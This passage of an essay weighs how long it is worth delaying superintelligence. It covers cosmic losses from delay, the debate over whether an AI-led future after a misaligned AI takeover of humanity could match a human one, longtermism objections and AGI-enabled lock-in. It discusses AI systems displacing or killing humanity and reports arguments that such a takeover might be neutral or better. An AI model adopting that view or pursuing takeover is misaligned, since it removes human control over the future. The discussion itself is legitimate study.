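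Waiting for a better AI successor could therefore be worthwhile even if every available one would avoid catastrophe. Improving the whole future by 1 percent is worth about as much as raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent. With a billion usable years and no background risk, either improvement would justify a delay of ten million years. So a successor that treated its least powerful minds slightly better, and kept doing so, could be worth a very long wait.

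## How much of the reachable universe each year of delay costs

Delay loses part of the future because the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, stars burn while nobody uses their energy, and other civilizations may claim territory first. The estimate that a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a ten-million-year wait assumed that each year of delay loses one billionth of the future. The real loss is probably smaller if humanity's successors would have the universe to themselves, but it could be larger if there are other civilizations.

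### Galaxies slipping out of reach

The space between groups of galaxies is stretching ever faster, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that this light can reach the "affectable universe". It is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are now. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

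The reachable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, the share lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 100 million years would lose 2 percent. A billion years would lose about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies (including the Milky Way) that gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

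Spacecraft will travel more slowly than light, which reduces what they can reach but hardly changes the share lost each year. A ship that maintains half the speed of light can reach half as far, and so an eighth of the volume. But the radius of that smaller sphere also shrinks half as fast, so the yearly share stays at one part in 5 billion. A civilization whose ships travelled below about 0.2 percent of light speed might never leave the Milky Way, and would then lose nothing to cosmic expansion.

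Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what a launch to every reachable galaxy would take. They imagine small probes that carry AI, land on an asteroid or planet, and build copies of themselves from the material there. Engineers would dismantle Mercury to make solar collectors, with each batch of collectors powering the mining for the next. On their assumptions this takes 31 years. Launchers near the Sun would then fire the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for slowing down. The type of fuel limits the speed:

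| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion |

These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because the probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them.

If the self-copying part of each probe weighed 30 grams, the most energy-intensive of these launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output. If it weighed 500 tons, the launch could use 11,400 years of that output. Even a delay that long would lose only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies. Nobody has built anything like these probes, and Armstrong and Sandberg show only that known physics seems to allow them.

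Speed matters far more than an early start. Probes that left a million years late at 99 percent of light speed would overtake probes travelling at 95 percent after about 24 million light-years, a very short distance compared with the size of the reachable universe. Years spent developing a faster engine could therefore increase the number of galaxies reached. Delaying AI by a year delays departure by a year only if the probes have to wait for AI, which seems likely because they would have to rebuild an industry unaided.

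### Starlight that nobody uses

The starlight wasted in Bostrom's original picture, of suns shining on empty rooms, is a very small part of a star's energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calculates that a star like the Sun radiates about 0.07 percent of its mass over its whole life. Spread over ten billion years, that is about one part in 15 trillion a year, roughly 3,000 times less than the share lost to cosmic expansion.

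This comparison assumes that an advanced civilization could extract energy from the rest of the mass. One possible method is to drop matter into a black hole. As the matter spirals in, it gives off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, about 80 times what it would have radiated in a star.

The loss would be greater if starlight were the only usable energy and all stars went out in 10 billion years. Ignoring the expansion of space, the number of galaxies a civilization could reach would grow with the cube of the time available, and each galaxy reached earlier would also supply light for longer. The total energy collected would then grow with the fourth power of the time, so a year's delay would lose 4 parts in 10 billion, or one in 2.5 billion. That is only twice the share lost to cosmic expansion, and the assumption is too pessimistic, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

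### Other civilizations

Estimates of how much territory aliens might claim rely on models, because nobody has found any aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model, in which "grabby" civilizations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and stop where they meet one another.

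The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. Advanced life probably requires several "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by a given time grows with the nth power of that time. Most advanced life should then appear far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars. Grabby civilizations would explain our early arrival because they will soon fill the universe, and a species like ours can arise only while there is still empty space.

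The model's three parameters are how often grabby civilizations arise, how steeply their chance of arising grows with time, and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues infer the speed from the fact that we see no such civilizations. Slow expanders would probably already be visible as huge altered patches in the sky, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

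The share of territory lost to each year of delay depends on how long expanding civilizations take to meet. Suppose humanity's descendants and their neighbours expand at the same speed and would meet after T years. If the descendants start a year late, the frontiers meet half a year's travel closer to Earth. If the neighbours are equally far away in every direction, the descendants lose about 1.5/T of their territory. They lose a smaller share if some neighbours are farther away.

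In one of the model's scenarios, civilizations expand at half the speed of light and the power is six. A quarter of them meet a neighbour within 488 million years, and three quarters within 2.2 billion. If the meeting comes after 488 million years, each year of delay loses about one part in 330 million. If it comes after 2.2 billion years, the loss is about one part in 1.5 billion. These figures are much less certain than those for cosmic expansion. The loss to rivals could be zero if the hard-steps account is wrong or if nobody else is expanding.

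### The total, and a delay of 100 years

| Cause | Share lost per year of delay |
|---|---|
| Cosmic expansion | 1 in 5 billion |
| Stars burning | 1 in 15 trillion |
| Rivals, if a meeting is 488 million years away | 1 in 330 million |
| Total without rivals | about 1 in 5 billion |
| Total with rivals | about 1 in 300 million |

The total with rivals is slightly too high, because they would stop a civilization long before it reached the distant galaxies that cosmic expansion is carrying away.

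Without rival civilizations, a 100-year delay loses one part in 50 million of the reachable universe. That is about 300 galaxies, more than five times as many as the Local Group contains, with between 20 trillion and 2,000 trillion stars. With rivals, the share lost rises to about one part in 3 million, but the number of galaxies lost falls because the territory is much smaller. Even a civilization that would have ended up with 30 million galaxies loses only about ten. Its neighbours might use those ten instead, so on an impersonal view the loss depends on whether they would put them to worse use.

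The reachable universe is so large that the tiny share lost to each year of delay is vast in absolute terms. A trillion-dollar fund that lost one part in 50 million would lose $20,000, which is a lot of money for most people but trivial for the fund.

An expected-value comparison can use either measure, as long as it uses the same one on both sides. If 300 lost galaxies count against a delay, then raising the chance of settling all 20 billion by one percentage point counts as an expected gain of 200 million in its favour. The total number of galaxies cancels out, as the number of lives did in the break-even formula, so the comparison depends on the share lost. Ord therefore says that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what civilization achieves in each galaxy by as much.

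### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Waiting might even increase what a civilization can do with its resources. Computers have to erase information to correct their errors, and under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Over about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of empty space will fall to a minimum roughly 10^30 times lower.

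Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization could perform up to 10^30 times as much computation if it saved its energy until the universe was much colder. Aliens may therefore be invisible because they are aestivating (sleeping through the summer). If the full multiplier were achievable, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation then than the whole observable universe could today. Ord doubts that anyone could build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures.

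Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives no reason to set out late. The civilizations it describes expand first and sleep afterwards, because waiting to expand would put some galaxies permanently out of reach. Each year of delay still loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization would gain nothing by sleeping before the very distant future. On their account, the resource computers use up is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The universe now has vast amounts of it, for instance wherever something hot is near something cold. A civilization can run an engine on the temperature difference and put the disorder from its computers into the colder object,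 without sending heat into the background radiation. Waiting would help only once the civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up all such differences.

This seems a strong reply, because the case for sleeping depends on the background radiation being the only place to put the disorder. But Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model leaves out features of the real radiation that could undermine both arguments. They also find that the cooling gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. The two sides disagree about when to use resources, but neither gives a reason to delay collecting them.

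### What could make the loss much larger

Nearby rival civilisations would change the figures most. If humanity's descendants would otherwise meet rivals on every side in only 1,000 years, a 100-year delay would reduce their territory by about 14 percent. Hanson and colleagues estimate a 1 percent chance of a meeting within 19 million years in the scenario with expansion at half the speed of light. Even if a meeting came that soon, each year of delay would reduce the territory by only about one part in 13 million.

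Seeing no expanding civilizations in the sky is only limited evidence that no such rival exists. Even a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would stay invisible until it had come halfway to Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could also spread quietly, doing little that anyone could see from a distance. If so, the lack of visible expansion is even weaker evidence that no rival is approaching.

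The rival could also come from Earth. *Space races*, a report on settling the universe as fast as possible, considers competition within a single civilization. If two powers had probes ready, one that waited a year could lose nearly everything. Most of the galaxies would still be settled, though, so from an impersonal point of view it would mainly matter which power used them better.

Ord's figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) reports signs, from the largest 3D map of the universe yet made, that it may be changing. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop for good, the number of reachable galaxies would have no finite limit, and the loss from expansion could almost disappear. But weakening could also lead to an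 eventual collapse, a possibility raised in WBHM's *Dark energy is weakening and the universe could (eventually) collapse, study says*. If dark energy instead grew denser as space expanded, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Either ending would set a deadline, and the sooner it came, the larger the share of the future that each year of waiting would use up. With 20 billion years left, the fourth-power rule gives a loss of roughly one part in 5 billion a year, about the same as Ord's figure. The loss would reach one part in 100 million a year only if the deadline were about 400 million years away.

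## Whether the argument holds when AI replaces humanity

The case for a long wait has so far assumed that a failed launch of superintelligence would mean losing nearly the whole future. That may be wrong if AI systems displace humanity and then settle space themselves, because they would still make use of the stars.

### A catastrophe of replacement

Barnett contrasts AI with an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, which he assumes would also end any chance of complex life evolving again and spreading through the universe. AI systems that killed everyone would survive and probably build their own civilization, which could settle the galaxies that humans would otherwise have settled. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but other lives might take the place of the 10^23 or more future lives that Bostrom counted.

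*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) makes the argument at more length and considers three reasons for wanting to delay AI. Total utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the universe as possible, can't tell whether delay would help. People who care mainly about those now alive should worry about what those people would lose through delay. Delay is clearly worthwhile only for people who value the survival of the human species for its own sake. They would postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions die, to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on this preference for the species, although its supporters present it as utilitarian.

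Not every AI catastrophe would be a replacement. Toby Tremlett, in a comment on Barnett's essay, points out that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail and the AI would stop too. An asteroid strike, on the other hand, might lead to a replacement. The one 66 million years ago wiped out most of the dinosaurs and cleared the way for mammals. If another intelligent species arose 66 million years after humans died out and did as well as humans would have, a billion-year future would lose less than 7 percent of its value. Barnett's main point still holds in light of both complications. The death of humanity and the loss of the future are different events, and inferring the second from the first requires a further premise.

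### The premise that restores the argument

The missing premise is that a human-led future would be worth more, in expectation, than a future led by the AI systems that took over. If H is the value of the first and A the value of the second, raising the chance of avoiding a takeover by Δp gains:

Δp × (H − A)

A human-led future may contain very few biological humans, because people might turn themselves into digital minds or build a successor and choose to hand over to it. For the asteroid, A is zero or close to it, so the gain is the full Δp × H, as in Bostrom's original argument. If AI replaces humanity, A depends on what the machines would do with the universe.

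The table shows the break-even delay for a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of takeover, assuming a billion usable years and a low initial risk.

| Value of the AI-led future, as a share of the human-led one | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million years |
| 50% | 5 million years |
| 99% | 100,000 years |
| 100% | zero |
| 120% | negative (minus 2 million years) |

A negative delay means that preventing the takeover would do harm. A utilitarian who believed the 120 percent figure should accept a delay of up to two million years to make a takeover one percentage point *more* likely. So the size of the future still makes the choice of successor matter far more than speed, but on this figure the machines are the better choice.

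The argument works even if the AI-led future is far from worthless. If that future were just one millionth worse than the human-led one, a ten-year pause that cut the risk by one percentage point would gain as much as the delay lost. David Denkenberger made a similar point in reply to Barnett, arguing that a takeover would be a merely local disaster only if the two futures were equal in value to within one part in a billion, and probably far closer than that. On Barnett's own figure of 10^23 lives, a difference of one part in 12 trillion would outweigh the eight billion people now alive. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two such different civilizations were that close in value.

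Barnett's argument doesn't require the AI-led and human-led futures to be equally good. Someone who thinks the AI-led future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as the human-led one would be certain that the two differ enormously in value, yet the expected difference would be zero. Denkenberger shows that a great deal depends on who controls the future, but that alone isn't a reason to prefer human control.

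Barnett answered him differently, saying that people who prevent a takeover today may only postpone it, gaining a little more time under human control rather than billions of years. Denkenberger also thinks that humans will probably lose control eventually, but replied that the stakes would remain astronomical even if the probability were 99.9999999 percent. That is true if they are measured in lives, but delay also loses an astronomical number of lives, which changes the comparison. If the AI-led future is worthless, the break-even delay falls from 10 million years to 100,000 when humans who avoid a takeover now have a 99 percent chance of suffering an equally bad one soon afterwards. At Denkenberger's figure, it falls to less than four days. A pause of several years could therefore still be justified at 99 percent, but not at Denkenberger's figure.

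### What would make an AI-led future worthless

William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) lists misaligned AI takeover alongside human extinction as a future of roughly zero value. Even a thriving machine civilization could be worth nothing if its members feel nothing, very little if they rarely feel anything good, and less than nothing if they suffer.

#### No experience

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a society of economic and technological marvels in which no being is conscious. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children" in a passage quoted by Bradshaw (2019) in *How worried should I be about a childless Disneyland?*. Philosophers call beings that matter in themselves "moral patients". Carlsmith, in *The stakes of AI moral status*, gives humans as the paradigm example and says many people would include some animals, such as a stray dog. If the AI systems that took over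 were not moral patients and created none, they could fill the galaxy and a utilitarian would still consider it empty.

Barnett thinks the worry that AIs would lack consciousness is confused, because it assumes without justification that living tissue has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. He points out in his 2024 essay that many people believe octopuses are conscious, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it is unlikely to be rare. He adds that leading theories of consciousness mostly concern how a mind processes information, and sophisticated AI systems could process it in the same way.

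Octopuses are good evidence that consciousness can arise in more than one kind of brain, but weaker evidence that it can arise in computers, because octopuses and humans both have nerve cells and both evolved in bodies they had to protect. Nobody knows whether a machine that behaves intelligently must also feel, and the argument holds as long as there is some doubt. If there is a 20 percent chance that the AI-led future would contain no experience, and it would otherwise be as good as the human-led one, its expected value is 80 percent of the human-led future's. A one-percentage-point cut in risk then justifies a delay of two million years.

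This calculation assumes that a human-led future would certainly contain experience, but it might not, because it would probably run mostly on computers too. Bradshaw worries about the mainly non-biological civilizations in most visions of a galactic future, whoever is in charge. If people copied their minds into machines that felt nothing, they would unintentionally create a future without experience themselves. Barnett also expects people to choose between conscious and unconscious AI workers mainly by cost, just as unaligned AIs would. But humans know from their own lives what experience is, which gives them a strong reason to check that a machine can have it before they move into one. A civilization that had never felt anything would lack that reason. AI succession therefore probably raises the risk of a future without experience by less than the chance that machines can't feel, but I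 see no reason to think it adds no risk.

Some utilitarians would not regard a future without feeling as worthless. Preference utilitarians value beings getting what they want, and Barnett says that on this view it may matter little whether those beings are conscious. A machine civilization that is worthless on a utilitarian theory that values only feelings could therefore be very valuable on this one.

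#### Goals unrelated to anything of value

In a thought experiment often used to illustrate a worthless future, an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett replies that the paperclip makers might enjoy their work. He sees no great difference in worth between a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch and an AI's desire for a paperclip, since fulfilling either could bring satisfaction, and that satisfaction would count. So a civilization with pointless goals would not necessarily have a worthless future.

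Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that most of the value in the future will come from people deliberately trying to create it, and that the value of enjoyment as a by-product of work would be tiny by comparison. Even two civilizations trying to create good experiences could disagree about which are best, and by the standards of one, the other might get a hundredth as much value from the same amount of computing.

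Barnett doubts that humans would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Many would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He also says an AI that selfishly makes itself happy adds as much well-being as one that makes somebody else equally happy. Greenblatt agrees that selfish happiness counts, but expects beings that others create on purpose to far outnumber selfish ones. He thinks a minority of altruists could have a large effect because their rivals may want other things. If 90 percent of people compete for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the remaining 10 percent could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

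The altruists could matter even without such a bargain. Suppose they control 10 percent of humanity's resources and get 100 times as much value from each unit as everyone else. If no AI in the AI-led future aimed at creating good lives, that future would be worth about 9 percent of the human-led one. The break-even delay would be roughly nine million years. To match the human-led future, the AIs would have to devote about 10 percent of their resources to creating good lives, and do it as well as the altruists do.

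Barnett thinks AI systems might come to care about what humans value, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of ideas about value. He accepts that a system could learn these ideas without caring about them. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks comparing AI to a corporation is as accurate as comparing it to a child. Christiano can imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. Such a company would know a great deal about what people enjoy, but would have no reason to use that knowledge once it had no human customers.

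#### Suffering

An AI-led future could also be worse than an empty one. A superintelligence might build worker minds that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to keep them on task, and not care that they suffered. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, suggests that an AI's experience could consist of spurts of agony that ease only when humans approve of its work. If the AI-led future were half as bad as the human-led one is good, its value in the table would be minus 50 percent, and the break-even delay would rise to 15 million years.

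Humans also have a poor record on suffering. Barnett says that people mostly bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, for example for meat. A human civilization could spread factory farming, or its digital equivalent, to other galaxies. The danger of suffering is therefore a reason to prevent an AI takeover only if the machines would cause more of it than people would. Humans feel sympathy, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, so there is some reason to expect people to cause less. But humans also torture one another out of hatred, which a machine might never feel, so a future ruled by a sadistic human dictator could easily be worse than one full of indifferent machines.

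### Is ignorance symmetric?

In his 2024 essay, Barnett finds considerations on both sides of whether an AI-led future would be better than a human-led one, and judges that aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral from a total utilitarian standpoint. If our uncertainty were symmetric, the expected difference in value between the two futures would be zero, and preventing a takeover would not justify any delay.

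Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks it would be strange for unknown values to serve utilitarianism as well as human values, since some humans are already utilitarians. He gives a simple model in the comments:

1. There are a million possible sets of values, and yours is one of them.
2. Humans hold 1,000 of these, including yours, and an aligned AI gives each of them equal weight. Yours gets a weight of one in 1,000.
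3. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. It will probably miss yours altogether, and the average weight it gives them is one in a million.

By your standards, then, the aligned AI is a thousand times better. You can conclude this without knowing anything about the unaligned AI's values, because a random change to your values usually takes them further from what you want.

Barnett objects to treating AI values as random, since AIs learn from human data, and this narrows the gap between human and AI control. If there were a 50 percent chance that the AI ended up with the same mix of values as humanity, the average weight on your values would be about half what it is under human control, and the break-even delay would be about five million years. Similarity to humans can't make the AI-led future better than the human-led one, though; for that, AIs would have to improve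 on human values. Barnett suggests they might, because they could lack attachments that get in the way of creating happy minds, such as the wish to keep nature as it is. But an AI without those attachments might also lack human sympathy, and then it would have little reason to create happy minds.

He also asks Shah whether the next generation of humans worries him, since their values are unknown too and utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Shah says he would worry if future people came to glorify war and slavery, but he expects them to share more of his values than an unaligned AI would, because they share more of his background.

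A more serious weakness of the model is that anyone in power could use it. A slaveholder in 1800 could have put his own values into it and concluded that he should stop abolitionists from ever running the country. In reply to Barnett's essay, Vasco Grilo similarly asks whether most other primates would have thought it bad for humans to take over. They probably would have, and they would have been right for their own sakes, but this doesn't settle whether the world became better overall. On an impersonal view, Shah's model supports human control only to the extent that human values, or the values people would reach after more thought, are better than a random draw. That seems likely for something as basic as caring whether others are in pain, but much less clear for the rest of what people now believe.

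Waiting could be better even under perfectly symmetric ignorance, if it helped people learn more before making an irreversible choice. Suppose again that the AI-led future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as the human-led one. Handing over immediately has the same expected value as never handing over. But people who found out which it was before deciding would hand over only in the good case, so on average they would get 150 percent of the value of a human-led future. Even a 1 percent chance of finding out would justify waiting about five million years. Barnett could reply that people might learn nothing by waiting, or that waiting might only entrench their existing bias towards humans.

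### The charge of speciesism

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett calls it speciesist to value humanity's survival for its own sake, because this rules out, even in principle, that an AI civilization could be just as valuable. The formula for the gain from avoiding a takeover includes no such preference. Both futures are measured in the same units, so avoiding a takeover counts as a loss whenever the AI-led future would be better. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is also neutral between species. The AI systems would continue Earth-originating intelligent life, so a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only if the AI-led future would be drastically worse. Barnett is right that people who treat every takeover as an existential catastrophe have skipped the step of showing this, but they may think it is obvious.

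Barnett's exchange with Shah shows that someone can fear a takeover without caring much about biology. Barnett asked him about genetically engineered humans, human minds uploaded to computers, and a conscious alien species that arrives on Earth with roughly human-level abilities. Shah was broadly comfortable with the first two, even though uploaded minds have no human bodies, because he expected their values to stay close to his own. He was more worried about the aliens. Denkenberger likewise told Barnett that a future with humanity in control needn't mean biological humans.

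Preferring beings who share one's values isn't necessarily favouritism. Utilitarians also judge the future by values they happen to hold. They think that happiness matters and paperclips don't, and few people would call this a bias against paperclip makers. They would be biased if they counted the same happiness for less because a machine felt it.

The charge does apply to some people. If a successor were certain to be as happy, kind and long-lasting as any human civilization could be, someone who would still wait ten million years to reduce its chance of taking over by one percentage point must value the human species for its own sake. They may be entitled to refuse to be replaced, but the size of the universe gives them no extra reason to wait, because the successor would use the stars as well as humans would.

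## Objections to deciding by the very distant future

Someone could agree that a human-led future would probably be better than an AI-led one and still refuse to base today's policy on that comparison. Nobody can predict what the world will be like in a million years, and civilization may not last that long. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers can also lead to strange conclusions.

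### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

Barnett points out that hardly anyone makes other decisions based on the very distant future. Researchers with decades of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would accept a ruinous war because of a calculation that it would do more good than harm over a billion years. He wants to judge AI by the effects people can foresee, such as faster medical progress and greater wealth. He would delay AI for one year to cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not for ten years to cut it by one point.

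Both answers make sense if only the eight billion people now alive count and AI would soon end most deaths. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points is then worth 800 million lives in expectation, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. Cutting it by one point is worth 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who die in ten years.

Barnett says that advocates of delay who justify a longer wait by its effects on the distant future must show that it would put civilization on a lastingly better course, not just that it would keep humans in charge for longer. If people hand over control to an AI system in 2040 rather than 2030, and the later system has the same values as the earlier one would have had, civilization follows the same course ten years later.

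Charlie Guthmann replied that some distant outcomes are easier to predict than others. A person who has never seen a rainforest couldn't name its animals, but could safely guess that they eat and drink. An observer five million years ago who knew that humans were coming couldn't have foreseen the details, but might have guessed that chimpanzees would lose out. Guthmann also objected that Barnett treats the harms of AI as unknowable and its benefits as assured.

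A remark by Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, strengthens this second objection. Grilo thinks the amount of change limits prediction, rather than the number of years. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, people might be able to predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. But then the benefits Barnett expects over the coming decades would be hard to predict too.

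### How quickly effects wash out

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models the worry about prediction. He imagines a charity that can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on trying to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

He deliberately makes the second option look weak by assuming that if everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

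Even if the money saves civilization, the difference it makes may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy civilization anyway, or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken their place. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", and after the first one it no longer matters what the charity did. If they happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the charity's choice still matters after t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate.

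He compares a future in which humans spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light with one in which they stay on Earth. The table shows how many times as much good the charity would do by reducing risk as by funding public health.

| Average time between nullifying events | If humans settle space | If humans stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
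| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, reducing risk is better if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below 0.000135 a year, or about one event every 7,400 years. If civilization stays on Earth, r must be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years, which would be hard to achieve on one planet. But these limits depend heavily on the pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival, and the future solar system held 100 times as much value as Earth does today, reducing risk would be better even with r as high as 0.006.

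Nobody knows the true rate of nullifying events, and Tarsney finds that this uncertainty strengthens the case for deciding by the distant future. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humans will settle space and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that nullifying events will be a million years apart. Reducing risk is then still 47 times as good as funding public health, because the future would be so valuable in that unlikely case. He concludes that the distant future probably matters most, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

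### Lock-in

AI could make nullifying events rare by making lock-in possible. This used to be one of the least developed parts of the case for caring about the distant future. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a much fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

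They start with why governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies invaded, leaders grew old and died, new technologies changed people's values, and subjects or soldiers rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A government that already dominated the world and had AGI could protect itself against all of this:

1. It could store its goals in digital minds and keep copies in many places. Error correction would prevent small faults from building up over millions of years.
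2. AI systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the government wouldn't need human supporters who might turn against it.
3. If the systems' values seemed to be drifting, the government could start up an unaltered copy of the original and ask it to judge. It could also have many copies vote.
4. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival power.

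Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. They think stability for a trillion years is also more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens intervene. But they argue only that people could build institutions this stable, not that they will, and doing so requires solving the alignment problem. Without a solution, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge. Those systems might have the same trouble controlling their own successors, so their values could drift too, and the first handover would matter less.

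In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill replies to the claim that the effects of present actions fade over time. He argues that constant change throughout history doesn't show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to shrink by about a third this century. Most of that reduction would come from events other than extinction or AI takeover, such as one country gaining control of the world, or rulers who never die.

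He also doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilization eventually. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. For someone who thinks any of these civilizations would be as good as a human one, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75 percent less than it first appears.

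However, lock-in meets only half of Barnett's demand, because it explains how the effects of a handover could last but not whether waiting would improve them. If waiting were as likely to produce a worse successor as a better one, its expected benefit would be zero no matter how long the successor ruled.

### Has caution ever paid off?

Some people defend delay on the more general principle that society should be more careful when the stakes are enormous. Barnett says he can't find a historical precedent that clearly supports this in hindsight. He sees no reason to think humanity would be better off if Britain had heavily regulated the Industrial Revolution and moved much more slowly.

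He is probably right about Britain, but the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to a handover because people could correct its mistakes as they went along. Parliament restricted child labour in factories after decades of abuse and passed a clean air law after a deadly smog in London. After a handover, people could make such corrections only if the AI systems let them.

Caution has better precedents. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and he chose a naval blockade. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet troops on the island already had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Caution about a new product also prevented harm in 1960 and 1961, when Frances Kelsey, a US drug regulator, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. In countries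 that had approved it, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

*On AI Doom* gives the early response to Covid as another example. Officials were reluctant to call it a pandemic, and two months later over 200,000 people had died and half the world's population was under stay-at-home orders. This is weaker evidence because it shows the harm from ignoring one real warning, but not how much would be lost by acting on every warning, including the false ones.

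Barnett's claim that caution has no clear precedent is therefore too strong. But none of these cases shows that delaying a very useful technology for decades would be worthwhile. Kennedy's blockade lasted about a month, and Kelsey kept one sedative off the market. The historical record also can't include the most extreme case, a gamble that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

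### If later centuries stay dangerous

Even effects that last as long as civilization are worth little if civilization won't last long. In Thorstad's example from *High risk, low reward*, every century is equally valuable and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. The chances of surviving one century (0.8), two centuries (0.64) and so on add up to 4, so the future is worth only four centuries in expectation.

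If people removed this century's risk completely, they would be sure of this century and could expect four more after it. That makes five centuries, a gain of only one. A pause that cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would gain ten years. Even if people could cut the risk by 90 percent in every century, they would gain just 45 centuries.

Space settlement would raise these numbers, but mainly for people who already expect the future to be safe. If the value of each century grew with the cube of time, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would be worth about 60 times as much as the present century. If the risk were only 0.2 percent per century, the same proportional cut would be worth about 75 million times as much as the present century.

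The "time of perils" reply, that the risk will fall after a dangerous period, depends on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 percent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving and should work hard to improve it. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

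Thorstad considers several reasons to think that humanity is in the position of the first person, and finds them all too weak:

- Humanity may become wiser and more united. But India and China each already contain over 15 percent of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that.
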